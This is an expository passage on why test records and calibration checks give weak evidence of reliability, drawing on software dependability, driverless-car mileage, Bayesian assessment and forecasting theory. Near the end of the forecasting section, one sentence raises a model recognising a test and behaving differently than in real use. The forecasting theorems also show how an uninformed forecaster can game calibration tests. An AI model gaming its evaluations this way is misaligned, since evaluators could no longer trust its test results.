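The most critical equipment on an airliner is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. A system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/*n* rule, testers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure,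 or about 340,000 years, to support a claim that a system meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

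Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by extrapolation. As programmers fix the faults they find, failures become rarer, and a statistical model can extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard once they had removed 23. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

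Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times the estimate. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults are those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

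They also asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if that person starts out knowing nothing. Suppose the software fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving *t* hours is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Treat every value of λ as equally plausible at the start. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem makes the high rates improbable, and averaging over the rates that remain gives

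$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

If *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. Someone who has watched the software run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without a failure.

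People seldom start from ignorance. An aircraft maker can point to experienced engineers, a careful process and earlier products that worked. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this as evidence but doubt that it can close so large a gap between the hours tested and the reliability claimed. If a company's method has produced a satisfactory system ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning from ignorance gives the next system an 11/12 chance of being satisfactory, which is far from near-certainty. Anyone who is confident of a median life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed in it before the test began.

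Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found the basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. After ten million simulated runs, the doubt is about whether the simulator resembles the real world and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted, rather than about the number of runs. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed at most one failure in ten million demands, and a proposed successor at most one in a billion.

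They also pointed out that their paper had set no fixed limit on what testing can support, although it was commonly read as saying that testing can never support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The strongest claim testing can support depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. A system that runs slowly in use is much easier to test if testers can run it quickly, as Butler and Finelli had also noted. If a hospital alarm's tolerable failure rate is one in 1,000, testing can readily check whether the alarm meets it, and the impossibility arguments do not apply.

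### How far a car must drive

Driverless cars fall between the hospital and the airliner. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 their crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles without a death would show that driverless cars are at least as safe. They used the zero-failure bound, solved for *n*:

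$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. More common events require fewer miles. For reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles would be enough.

These figures assume that no one dies during the test. If the cars sometimes kill people, as Kalra and Paddock expected, the test needs many more miles. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

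Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost exactly the distance in the zero-death calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas. Its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%.

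Waymo could show this without the billions of miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures for two reasons. Crashes with serious injuries are far more common than deaths, and a 95% reduction takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% one.

A record with no failures is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when it covers more miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. The Los Angeles record covers 67.1 million miles, which puts the zero-failure limit at 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. Atlanta has only 8.6 million miles, so the limit there is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash.

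The record does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, we would have just under 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate. With one death, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

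A large fall in serious injuries is still a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction contribute to both. But that inference is sound only if the reduction carries over to the kinds of crash that kill people, and the reduction varies by kind. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The doubts that Littlewood and Strigini described about simulators apply to this evidence.

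In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator (the rule was relaxed in 2025), whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The institute therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers over the same distance. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 82%.

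The institute's results differed widely between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, but it only began limited operation there in 2024, and the sample was too small for a clear result. The study is only partly independent of Waymo. The crash data comes from reports that the companies file, and the mileage comes from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

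Waymo states several limits to its own comparison. Its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither the cars' record nor the human benchmark includes it. The figures leave out freeways, where the cars have driven few miles, and do not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. They also combine every version of the software since the service began. Waymo decides whether a new version is "safe enough" before release, from its safety case rather than from the crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and Waymo later uses the crash record to check that process.

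Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation gave 400 years for driving 8.8 billion miles. In a mailing-list exchange, a critic called this "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting the cars operate on a large scale. Whether a large fleet has proved safe after years on the road is a different question. Regulators face the same difficulty with airliners. Most types turn out to have low accident rates, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will be an exception. Waymo covered most of its 271.3 million miles while carrying paying passengers, so the evidence that might have justified starting the service became available only after it had started.

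### Adding what is known beforehand

The zero-failure bound uses only the record, but as Strigini points out, nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives. Bayes' theorem can combine that confidence with the record, but it needs a prior, meaning a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone could defend a complete prior, though an engineer might be able to defend a single claim, such as being 90% sure that the rate is below a given figure. When the record contains few or no failures, the rest of the prior, which the engineer has to invent, can determine the answer.

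In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than inventing a full prior for the failure rate. Infinitely many priors agree with those beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim once the observed results are included.

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that its model is wrong about at most 0.3% of patients. Before the test, it is 50% confident that the rate is no more than 0.1%, and has no other opinion about it. The least favourable prior puts 50% at exactly 0.1%, the highest rate consistent with that belief, and 50% just above 0.3%, the lowest rate at which the claim is false. This makes a perfect record as unlikely as possible if the model is good and as likely as possible if it is bad. A model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 patients right, and a model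 with a 0.3% failure rate has a 5% chance. After a perfect record, the hospital's confidence in its claim is 37/(37 + 5), or about 88%. Any other prior consistent with its initial belief would give at least this much confidence.

In general, if the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε and then sees *n* successes, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most *p* (for *p* greater than ε) is

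$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this to the RAND problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Suppose a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver and is 90% confident, before any road tests, that it has succeeded. It then needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. If it is only 10% confident at the start, it needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two.

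The sevenfold difference comes entirely from what the company believed before the first mile, so the company needs separate evidence for that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods, unlike the learned parts. Without such evidence, a company's 90% confidence does not justify the shorter test. With this prior, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than a human, because the company stated no belief about failure rates below that level.

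Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another, and that the result is guaranteed to be conservative only under the statistical model the assessor has assumed. If that model leaves something out, the result may be too optimistic.

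In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a driverless car that decides whether to let the car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it has worked without failure for long enough to reach 95% confidence and then fails once. A further run of successes restores the confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred. But if the log also records which kind of failure it was, the guaranteed confidence can drop to zero and stay there however long the monitor then works.

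The reason is that the assessor's beliefs may allow for a good monitor that never makes that kind of mistake. Under the least favourable prior, every good monitor is of this type, so a single such mistake proves that the monitor is not good. An assessor with evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of mistake can regain confidence, but only slowly. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor using the detailed log then needs to see about 10 trillion more correct decisions, a thousand times as many as with the vaguer log. The vaguer log is more reassuring only because it leaves out information. A hospital has the same problem if it records "one wrong answer" without saying whether it was a false alarm or a missed patient.

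### When the cases are not independent

The reasoning so far assumes that the cases are independent. If the hospital's 1,000 records came from 250 people admitted four times each, and the model tended to be right on all of a person's admissions or wrong on all of them, the record would provide little more evidence than 250 independent cases. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 1.2% instead of 0.3%.

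Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the result of one test affect the probability of failure in the next. They found that if the assessor gives any starting probability to positive correlation, meaning that successes tend to follow successes, a long enough run without failures will eventually undermine confidence in any limit on the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026) also find that the guaranteed confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero.

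A made-up example shows how more successes can reduce confidence. Suppose there are three possibilities for a model:

- Good: it fails independently in one case in 10,000.
- Bad: it fails independently in one case in 50.
- Clustered: it also fails in one case in 50 over the long run, but its failures come in long stretches. The whole test has a 98% chance of falling in a stretch with no failures.

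| Possibility | At the start | After 1,000 successes | After 100,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 98.8% | 0.4% |
| Bad | 9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Clustered | 1% | 1.2% | 99.6% |

The first 1,000 successes rule out the bad model. A good model whose failures are independent would be expected to fail about ten times in 100,000 cases, so it would be very unlikely to produce this run, which had no failures. The clustered model explains the run better.

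Real causes of such runs are easy to find. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are easier than the ones in use, and faulty marking that counts failures as successes. A driverless car might cover a million miles in fine weather. The hospital could test its alarm during a quiet summer, or copy the outcomes from a database that had stopped recording deaths.

The collapse to zero is a worst case that depends on the prior. If the assessor also gave some probability to a model that fails once in ten million cases, the clean run would support that model too, and confidence would not collapse. The least favourable prior excludes such a model by assigning every good model the highest failure rate allowed. A few hundred cases from a winter with influenza would test the clustered explanation better than another 100,000 from the same quiet summer.

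### Whether a record survives an update

Developers often change their models, and a record applies only to the version that produced it. Salako and Muhammad state that their results apply only between significant software updates. Even a repair can mean that the record has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in the repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a neural network is a more drastic change than repairing a line of code, since it can alter every parameter.

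Zhao and colleagues note that if a test car killed someone, the company would have to redesign it, and the redesign might make the data on deaths obsolete. Waymo's 271.3 million miles raise a milder form of this problem, because more than one version of the software drove them. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that researchers commonly combine versions when they study safety technologies such as automatic braking. Combining versions is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it provides less evidence about later versions.

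Discarding the old record seems too strict if the change was small, and keeping all of it seems too lenient. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases in between. The assessor states a belief about how the unknown failure rate before the change relates to the unknown rate after it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give an example in which the car stays the same but the season changes. The car has driven through 1,000 traffic situations in autumn and winter and 200 in spring and summer, the autumn and winter ones without a failure. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. Weather and traffic data also make the assessor 90% confident that the car is no more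 likely to fail in summer than in winter. The guaranteed confidence that the car fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000 is 84.4% without the winter record and 89.9% with it.

In this example, 1,000 old situations count as much as about 120 new ones. The benefit of adding more old situations levels off, because a longer winter record cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt that summer might be worse. The method shows how much weight to give an old record only after someone has justified the 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse, which may be hard to do for software. Weather data can show that summer has less rain, but no comparable measurement shows that a retrained network is at least as good as the old one in every situation that matters. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for future work.

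The hospital can run the new version of its model on the charts of the same 1,000 patients and compare the answers with what happened to them, because a model that only reads charts cannot change past outcomes. A car company mostly lacks this option because a car's decisions affect what other drivers do next, so replaying old journeys with new software requires simulating their reactions. But the 3/*n* rule stops applying if the hospital model's developers then adjust it to fit those patients, as the hydrologists did with the second half of their data.

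## How uninformed forecasts can pass tests of probability

The 3/*n* rule applies only to answers that are plainly right or wrong. A forecast of 30% is neither, so testers judge many forecasts together, usually by checking calibration. A forecaster can pass that check with little or no knowledge of the subject.

Weather is the usual example. For each forecast *d* that a forecaster uses, let *n*(*d*) be the number of days with that forecast and *ā*(*d*) the share of those days on which it rained. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, defines the calibration error over *T* days as

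$$K = \sum_{d} \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\big|\bar{a}(d) - d\big|,$$

which is the average gap between what the forecaster said and how often it then rained. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an error of zero.

Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, so that it rains on 30% of days. Ann knows each day's chance and announces it. Ben knows only the average and says 30% every day. In the long run both are calibrated, but Ben's forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

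The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared distance between the forecast *c* and the outcome *a*, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, so a lower score is better:

$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t - a_t)^2.$$

Ben's penalty is 0.49 on the 30% of days when it rains and 0.09 on the other days, for an average of 0.21. Ann's penalty is 0.01 on the 90% of days when her forecast is off by 0.1 and 0.81 on the 10% when it is off by 0.9, for an average of 0.09.

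*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts. One is a squared version of the calibration error. The other, refinement, is how much the outcomes vary among days that received the same forecast. Ann sorts the days into a mostly wet group and a mostly dry group, and Ben leaves them all in one. Calibration depends only on whether the forecast for each group matches how often it rained in that group, but separating the wetter days from the drier ones takes knowledge of the weather.

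An expert can also hide knowledge and stay calibrated. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, take weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%, and compare three sets of forecasts over ten days:

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% after rain, 20% after a dry day | Yes | 0.16 |
| Blurred: a mixture of 60% and 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
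| Exaggerated: 100% after rain, 0% after a dry day | No | 0.20 |

The exaggerated forecasts fail the calibration test and still have a better Brier score than the blurred ones, which pass it.

### A score ranks forecasters

Like the log loss that developers use in training, the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance of rain is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

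The first term on the right is zero only if *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by announcing the true chance if they know it. The second term is the penalty that remains even then, and the tester does not know how large it is. Ann's record would look the same whether 0.09 is the best score anyone could get or a colleague with better instruments could predict each evening exactly whether it would rain, and so score zero.

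The remaining penalty also varies by subject. A hospital model that gave every patient a 4.6% chance of deteriorating would score 0.044, half Ann's penalty, although its forecasts would not distinguish between patients.

A score can therefore show that one forecaster is better than another without showing that either is right. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin determines whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.41. The lower score correctly ranks the first forecaster above the second, although both give the wrong probability every day.

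### Calibration with no knowledge at all

Ben knew how often it rains, but in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) Foster and Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated in the long run, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Hart recalls that journals kept rejecting the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the first technical report.

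The forecaster has to randomise. If the forecasts were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast would then differ by at least 50 percentage points from the actual frequency of rain on the days it was given. Choosing partly at random prevents this, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

Hart's proof that a suitable way of randomising exists has four steps:

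1. **The game.** A forecaster and an imaginary rainmaker play for *T* days. Each day the forecaster picks one of the values 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, and the rainmaker picks rain or no rain. Both remember all the earlier days, but neither sees the other's choice for today before choosing. The forecaster wants a small calibration error and the rainmaker wants a large one.
2. **An easy case.** Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any coin tosses in it. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most 5 points of error, and over enough days luck mostly averages out.
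3. **The swap.** John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games with finitely many strategies in which players may randomise. If a player has a good reply to each strategy of the opponent, the theorem says, that player also has a single strategy that is good against all of them.
4. **The result.** The forecaster has a good reply to every rainmaker, by step 2. So there is one recipe for random forecasts that works against every rainmaker, and it requires no knowledge of the weather.

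Hart points out that the swap in step 3 is valid only because the game is finite and the players may randomise. Such a swap is not valid in general. For example, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. Hart also shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of one.

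The minimax argument proves that a recipe exists without giving one, but others have since written out explicit recipes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a family of methods that work purely by correcting past mistakes. To judge a candidate forecast, the method adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to days with forecasts similar to the candidate. If the total is positive at 100%, the method has been forecasting too low and announces 100%. If the total is negative at 0%, it announces 0%. Otherwise the total crosses zero at some value in between, and the method announces that value. This version does not need to randomise, because it only has to achieve a slightly weaker kind of calibration that treats neighbouring forecasts together.

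Cruder tests are even easier to pass. If the tester compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days, a forecaster can pass by announcing a 100% chance of rain after every rainy day and 0% after every dry one. After 1,000 days, the two averages differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Another test might require the forecaster to name an amount each day so that the next day's rainfall is below it 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass by naming an impossibly high amount on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

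### Other tests fail in the same way

Perhaps calibration is just a poor test. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that the trouble is much more general. As Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, restate the result, it applies to any test that meets three conditions:

- It uses only the forecasts that the forecaster actually made and the outcomes that followed.
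- It gives its verdict by a fixed date.
- Whatever process produces the weather, someone who announces the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%.

For any such test, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test in advance can randomise forecasts to pass with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever sequence of weather occurs. The proof uses the same swap as Hart's. For each process that might generate the weather, a forecaster who knew it could pass by reporting its true probabilities. A version of the minimax theorem then shows that a single strategy works against every process.

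Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result to tests with no fixed deadline, and Eran Shmaya extended it to tests that require an infinite record. All three results show that a cheating strategy exists, but not how to build one.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, explain what this means for a client hiring a forecaster. The client might offer a fee and threaten a larger penalty for failing the test, hoping that only real experts will accept. But an ignorant forecaster who can be almost sure of passing will accept too. The client knows before the test begins that the forecaster will almost certainly pass, so there is little point in running it.

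### Ways out, and what they cost

Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the result by dropping the first condition. Their test requires the forecaster to provide a complete theory before the first day. The theory must give the chance of rain after every possible history, including those that will never happen.

The tester lists weather sequences so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. Around each listed sequence, the tester marks a region containing all the sequences that agree with it up to some day, chosen late enough that the theory assigns the marked regions almost no total probability. The tester then repeats this with smaller and smaller regions. A theory fails if the actual weather falls in a marked region every time but is not one of the listed sequences. A true theory assigns such weather zero probability, so a real expert passes. But however an ignorant forecaster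 randomizes among theories, there are weather sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

The set of these sequences is large in a topological sense, but it can still have a very low probability. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they do not recommend the test.

We can also weaken the third condition by making a strong assumption about the weather. Sandroni and Shmaya study exchangeable processes, in which the probability of a sequence of wet and dry days doesn't depend on their order. Such a process behaves as if someone had drawn one coin from a bag of differently weighted coins and then tossed it every day. An expert knows what is in the bag, but an ignorant forecaster can invent a bag and learn from the tosses, and before long the two will make nearly the same forecasts.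 Sandroni and Shmaya prove that the ignorant forecaster can still pass with any finite record. With an infinite record, they can construct a test that works, because the forecasts then determine exactly which bag the forecaster had in mind and the outcomes determine exactly how the coin was weighted.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. Kavaler and Smorodinsky multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and rank the two by the ratio of these products. After 30 days, Ann's forecasts would typically make the record about 5,000 times as probable as Ben's would, although luck could make that figure much higher or lower. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that if the two forecasts differ enough, the comparison identifies the better-informed forecaster within a fixed time. In an earlier paper, *On comparison of expert* (2017), they report a related result by Al-Najjar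 and Weinstein that if one of two forecasters knows the true process, either the comparison identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts are also close to the truth. This result does not apply when neither forecaster knows the process, and the winner may then be someone who says 60% about a fair coin.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) redefine an expert as someone who need not know the answer in advance but can investigate it, which an impostor cannot do. Suppose a treatment either works in 75% of patients or fails in 75%, and a small pilot study correctly identifies which is true 75% of the time. A client pays a forecaster $36 to say which result is less likely for the next patient, and charges $80 if that result happens. Someone who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely has a 50% chance of being charged and expects to lose $4. An expert with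 the same opinion who runs the pilot cuts that chance to 37.5% and expects to make $6, less the cost of the study. But an impostor with a firm opinion, even a mistaken one, will still take the contract, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every impostor while attracting every expert.

### Models that are not trying to pass

The cheating forecaster in these theorems knows the test, sees each outcome and chooses the next forecast accordingly. The hospital's model does none of this on the 1,000 patients held out from its training. Its parameters are fixed and it receives no information about how earlier patients fared, so it cannot adjust later forecasts to offset earlier errors. Suppose that about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk deteriorate, as do about 10% of those it gives a 10% risk. If there are many patients in each group, luck is a poor explanation. The model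 must be using something that is correlated with deterioration in patients like these, though that may be a shortcut such as how often the nurses took readings.

The theorems show that the record alone cannot rule out an ignorant forecaster. Here the hospital also knows how the model produced its forecasts, so the theorems are not a reason to ignore a good test of a fixed model.

That evidence gets weaker if someone keeps adjusting the model to its results. Foster and Hart describe a simple correction that replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when the model gave that forecast before. If it has rained on 40% of the days given a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. Over time this removes the part of the Brier score due to poor calibration, whatever the weather, and a randomised version guarantees that the corrected forecasts are calibrated. The correction is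 useful, but a hospital that applies it to its model every week should expect good calibration whether or not the model can tell sick patients from healthy ones, so good calibration is no longer much evidence about the model.

Passing these tests also gives little information about next week. Perdomo and Recht stress that the guarantees hold for any sequence, including one with no pattern, so they cannot depend on the future resembling the past. Anyone who uses the corrected forecasts to make a decision has to add that assumption.

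Olszewski and Sandroni note that an ignorant forecaster can prepare for any one test of this kind, but not for all of them at once. If the tester picks the test at random, the forecaster can still prepare if it knows the odds of each. Choosing a new test after the developers have finalised the model does help, provided the model cannot recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

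### Correct as far as the tests can tell

If no record can establish the true probabilities, one response is to ask for less. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a standard that is relative to a stated list of tests. They imagine a medical board checking a model that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files in which the outcomes are either real or drawn at random using the model's probabilities. The model meets the standard if no test on the list can tell the two kinds of file apart. In symbols, for every test *A* on the list,

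$$\Big|\Pr[A(i, o_i^{*}) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i) = 1]\Big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where *i* is a patient drawn at random, *o*\* the real outcome, *õ* the simulated one and ε the tolerance.

Of the 200 patients who each had a forecast of 10%, 20 deteriorated, and 18 of those were among the 100 surgical patients. Suppose the test outputs 1 if a patient had surgery and deteriorated. It outputs 1 for 9% of the real files (18 of 200) and for about 5% of the simulated ones (10 of 200). The model therefore fails the test if the tolerance is 1 percentage point.

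Dwork and colleagues also show how to repair a model that fails. The developer finds a test that can tell the files apart, shifts the model's probabilities in the direction the test reveals, and starts again. In the example, this means raising the predicted risk for surgical patients and lowering it for everyone else. Each round brings the model measurably closer to the true probabilities, so the process must stop after a limited number of rounds, of the order of 1/ε², however complicated the real causes of deterioration are.

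A model that passes the tests may still be far from the truth. Suppose half of the patients are certain to deteriorate and half are certain not to, but none of the tests can distinguish the two groups from their charts. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of deteriorating then passes, although each forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose.

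The board's access to the model also affects what it can detect. It might see only the files, or it might also see the model's forecasts. If it sees both, the standard is essentially equivalent to calibration across many overlapping groups of patients. The board might also be able to test the model on invented patients, or to read its code. Dwork and colleagues prove, under a widely held assumption about how hard certain computations are, that a model may have to be far more complex to pass the tests of a board that can use invented patients. They argue from this that auditors of high-stakes models should at least be able to test them on invented cases, instead of receiving only a list of past predictions.

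*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) brings the idea back to Foster and Vohra's setting, in which the data may follow no pattern. It gives an efficient method that passes infinitely many tests at once on any sequence of outcomes, and the average gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. The method can forecast rainfall in all 50 American states together and pass tests of both the average for each state and the tendency of Massachusetts and Rhode Island to get rain on the same day. It can also forecast the next word or word-piece in a text, as a language model does. Farina and Perdomo state that the method does not guarantee forecasts close to the true probabilities, and in their setting true probabilities need not exist.

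Someone still has to choose the tests, and *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) describes a way to learn one from data. A second model is trained on held-out cases to tell real outcomes from those simulated by the original model. If it can tell them apart, the original model is wrong somewhere. If it can't, the original may be right, or the second model may have been too weak or had too few cases to learn from.

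All of these tests can use only the information in the file. If the hospital's charts did not record surgery, no test on the 200 patients could compare the surgical patients with the rest, and a model that forecast 10% for everyone might pass every test. The same model could fail once the hospital added surgery to the charts.

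## How different models produce the same record

To treat the record as support for the model, the hospital also has to assume that no rival model fits the same 1,000 patients but gives different answers for new ones. Goodman's "grue" example shows that such rivals always exist in principle, such as a model that gives the same answers until midnight and then reverses them. Nobody would build that model, but ordinary training can produce much more plausible rivals.

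Suppose the charts show both fast breathing and the possible shortcut mentioned earlier, frequent blood-pressure readings by worried nurses. In the record, all 46 patients who deteriorated had both signs and the other 954 had neither. A model that uses only breathing is right about all 1,000 patients, and so is a model that uses only the readings.

| Patient | Number in the record | Breathing model | Readings model |
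|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 46 | Pages a nurse | Pages a nurse |
| Neither sign | 954 | No page | No page |
| Fast breathing only | 0 | Pages a nurse | No page |
| Frequent readings only | 0 | No page | Pages a nurse |

The two models give different outputs for every patient who has one sign without the other. On a short-staffed night, nobody may have time to take extra readings from a patient who is breathing fast, so the readings model will not page. If the ward buys machines that take readings every hour, it will page for everyone.

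Training can also produce any mixture of the two. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the patient is breathing fast and 0 if not, let *x*<sub>2</sub> do the same for frequent readings, and suppose the model's formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - 4)}},$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the parameters that training adjusts. In the record *x*<sub>1</sub> always equals *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the probability depends only on the sum *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>. All models with the same sum give identical probabilities for all 1,000 patients, so no measure of accuracy or calibration can separate them.

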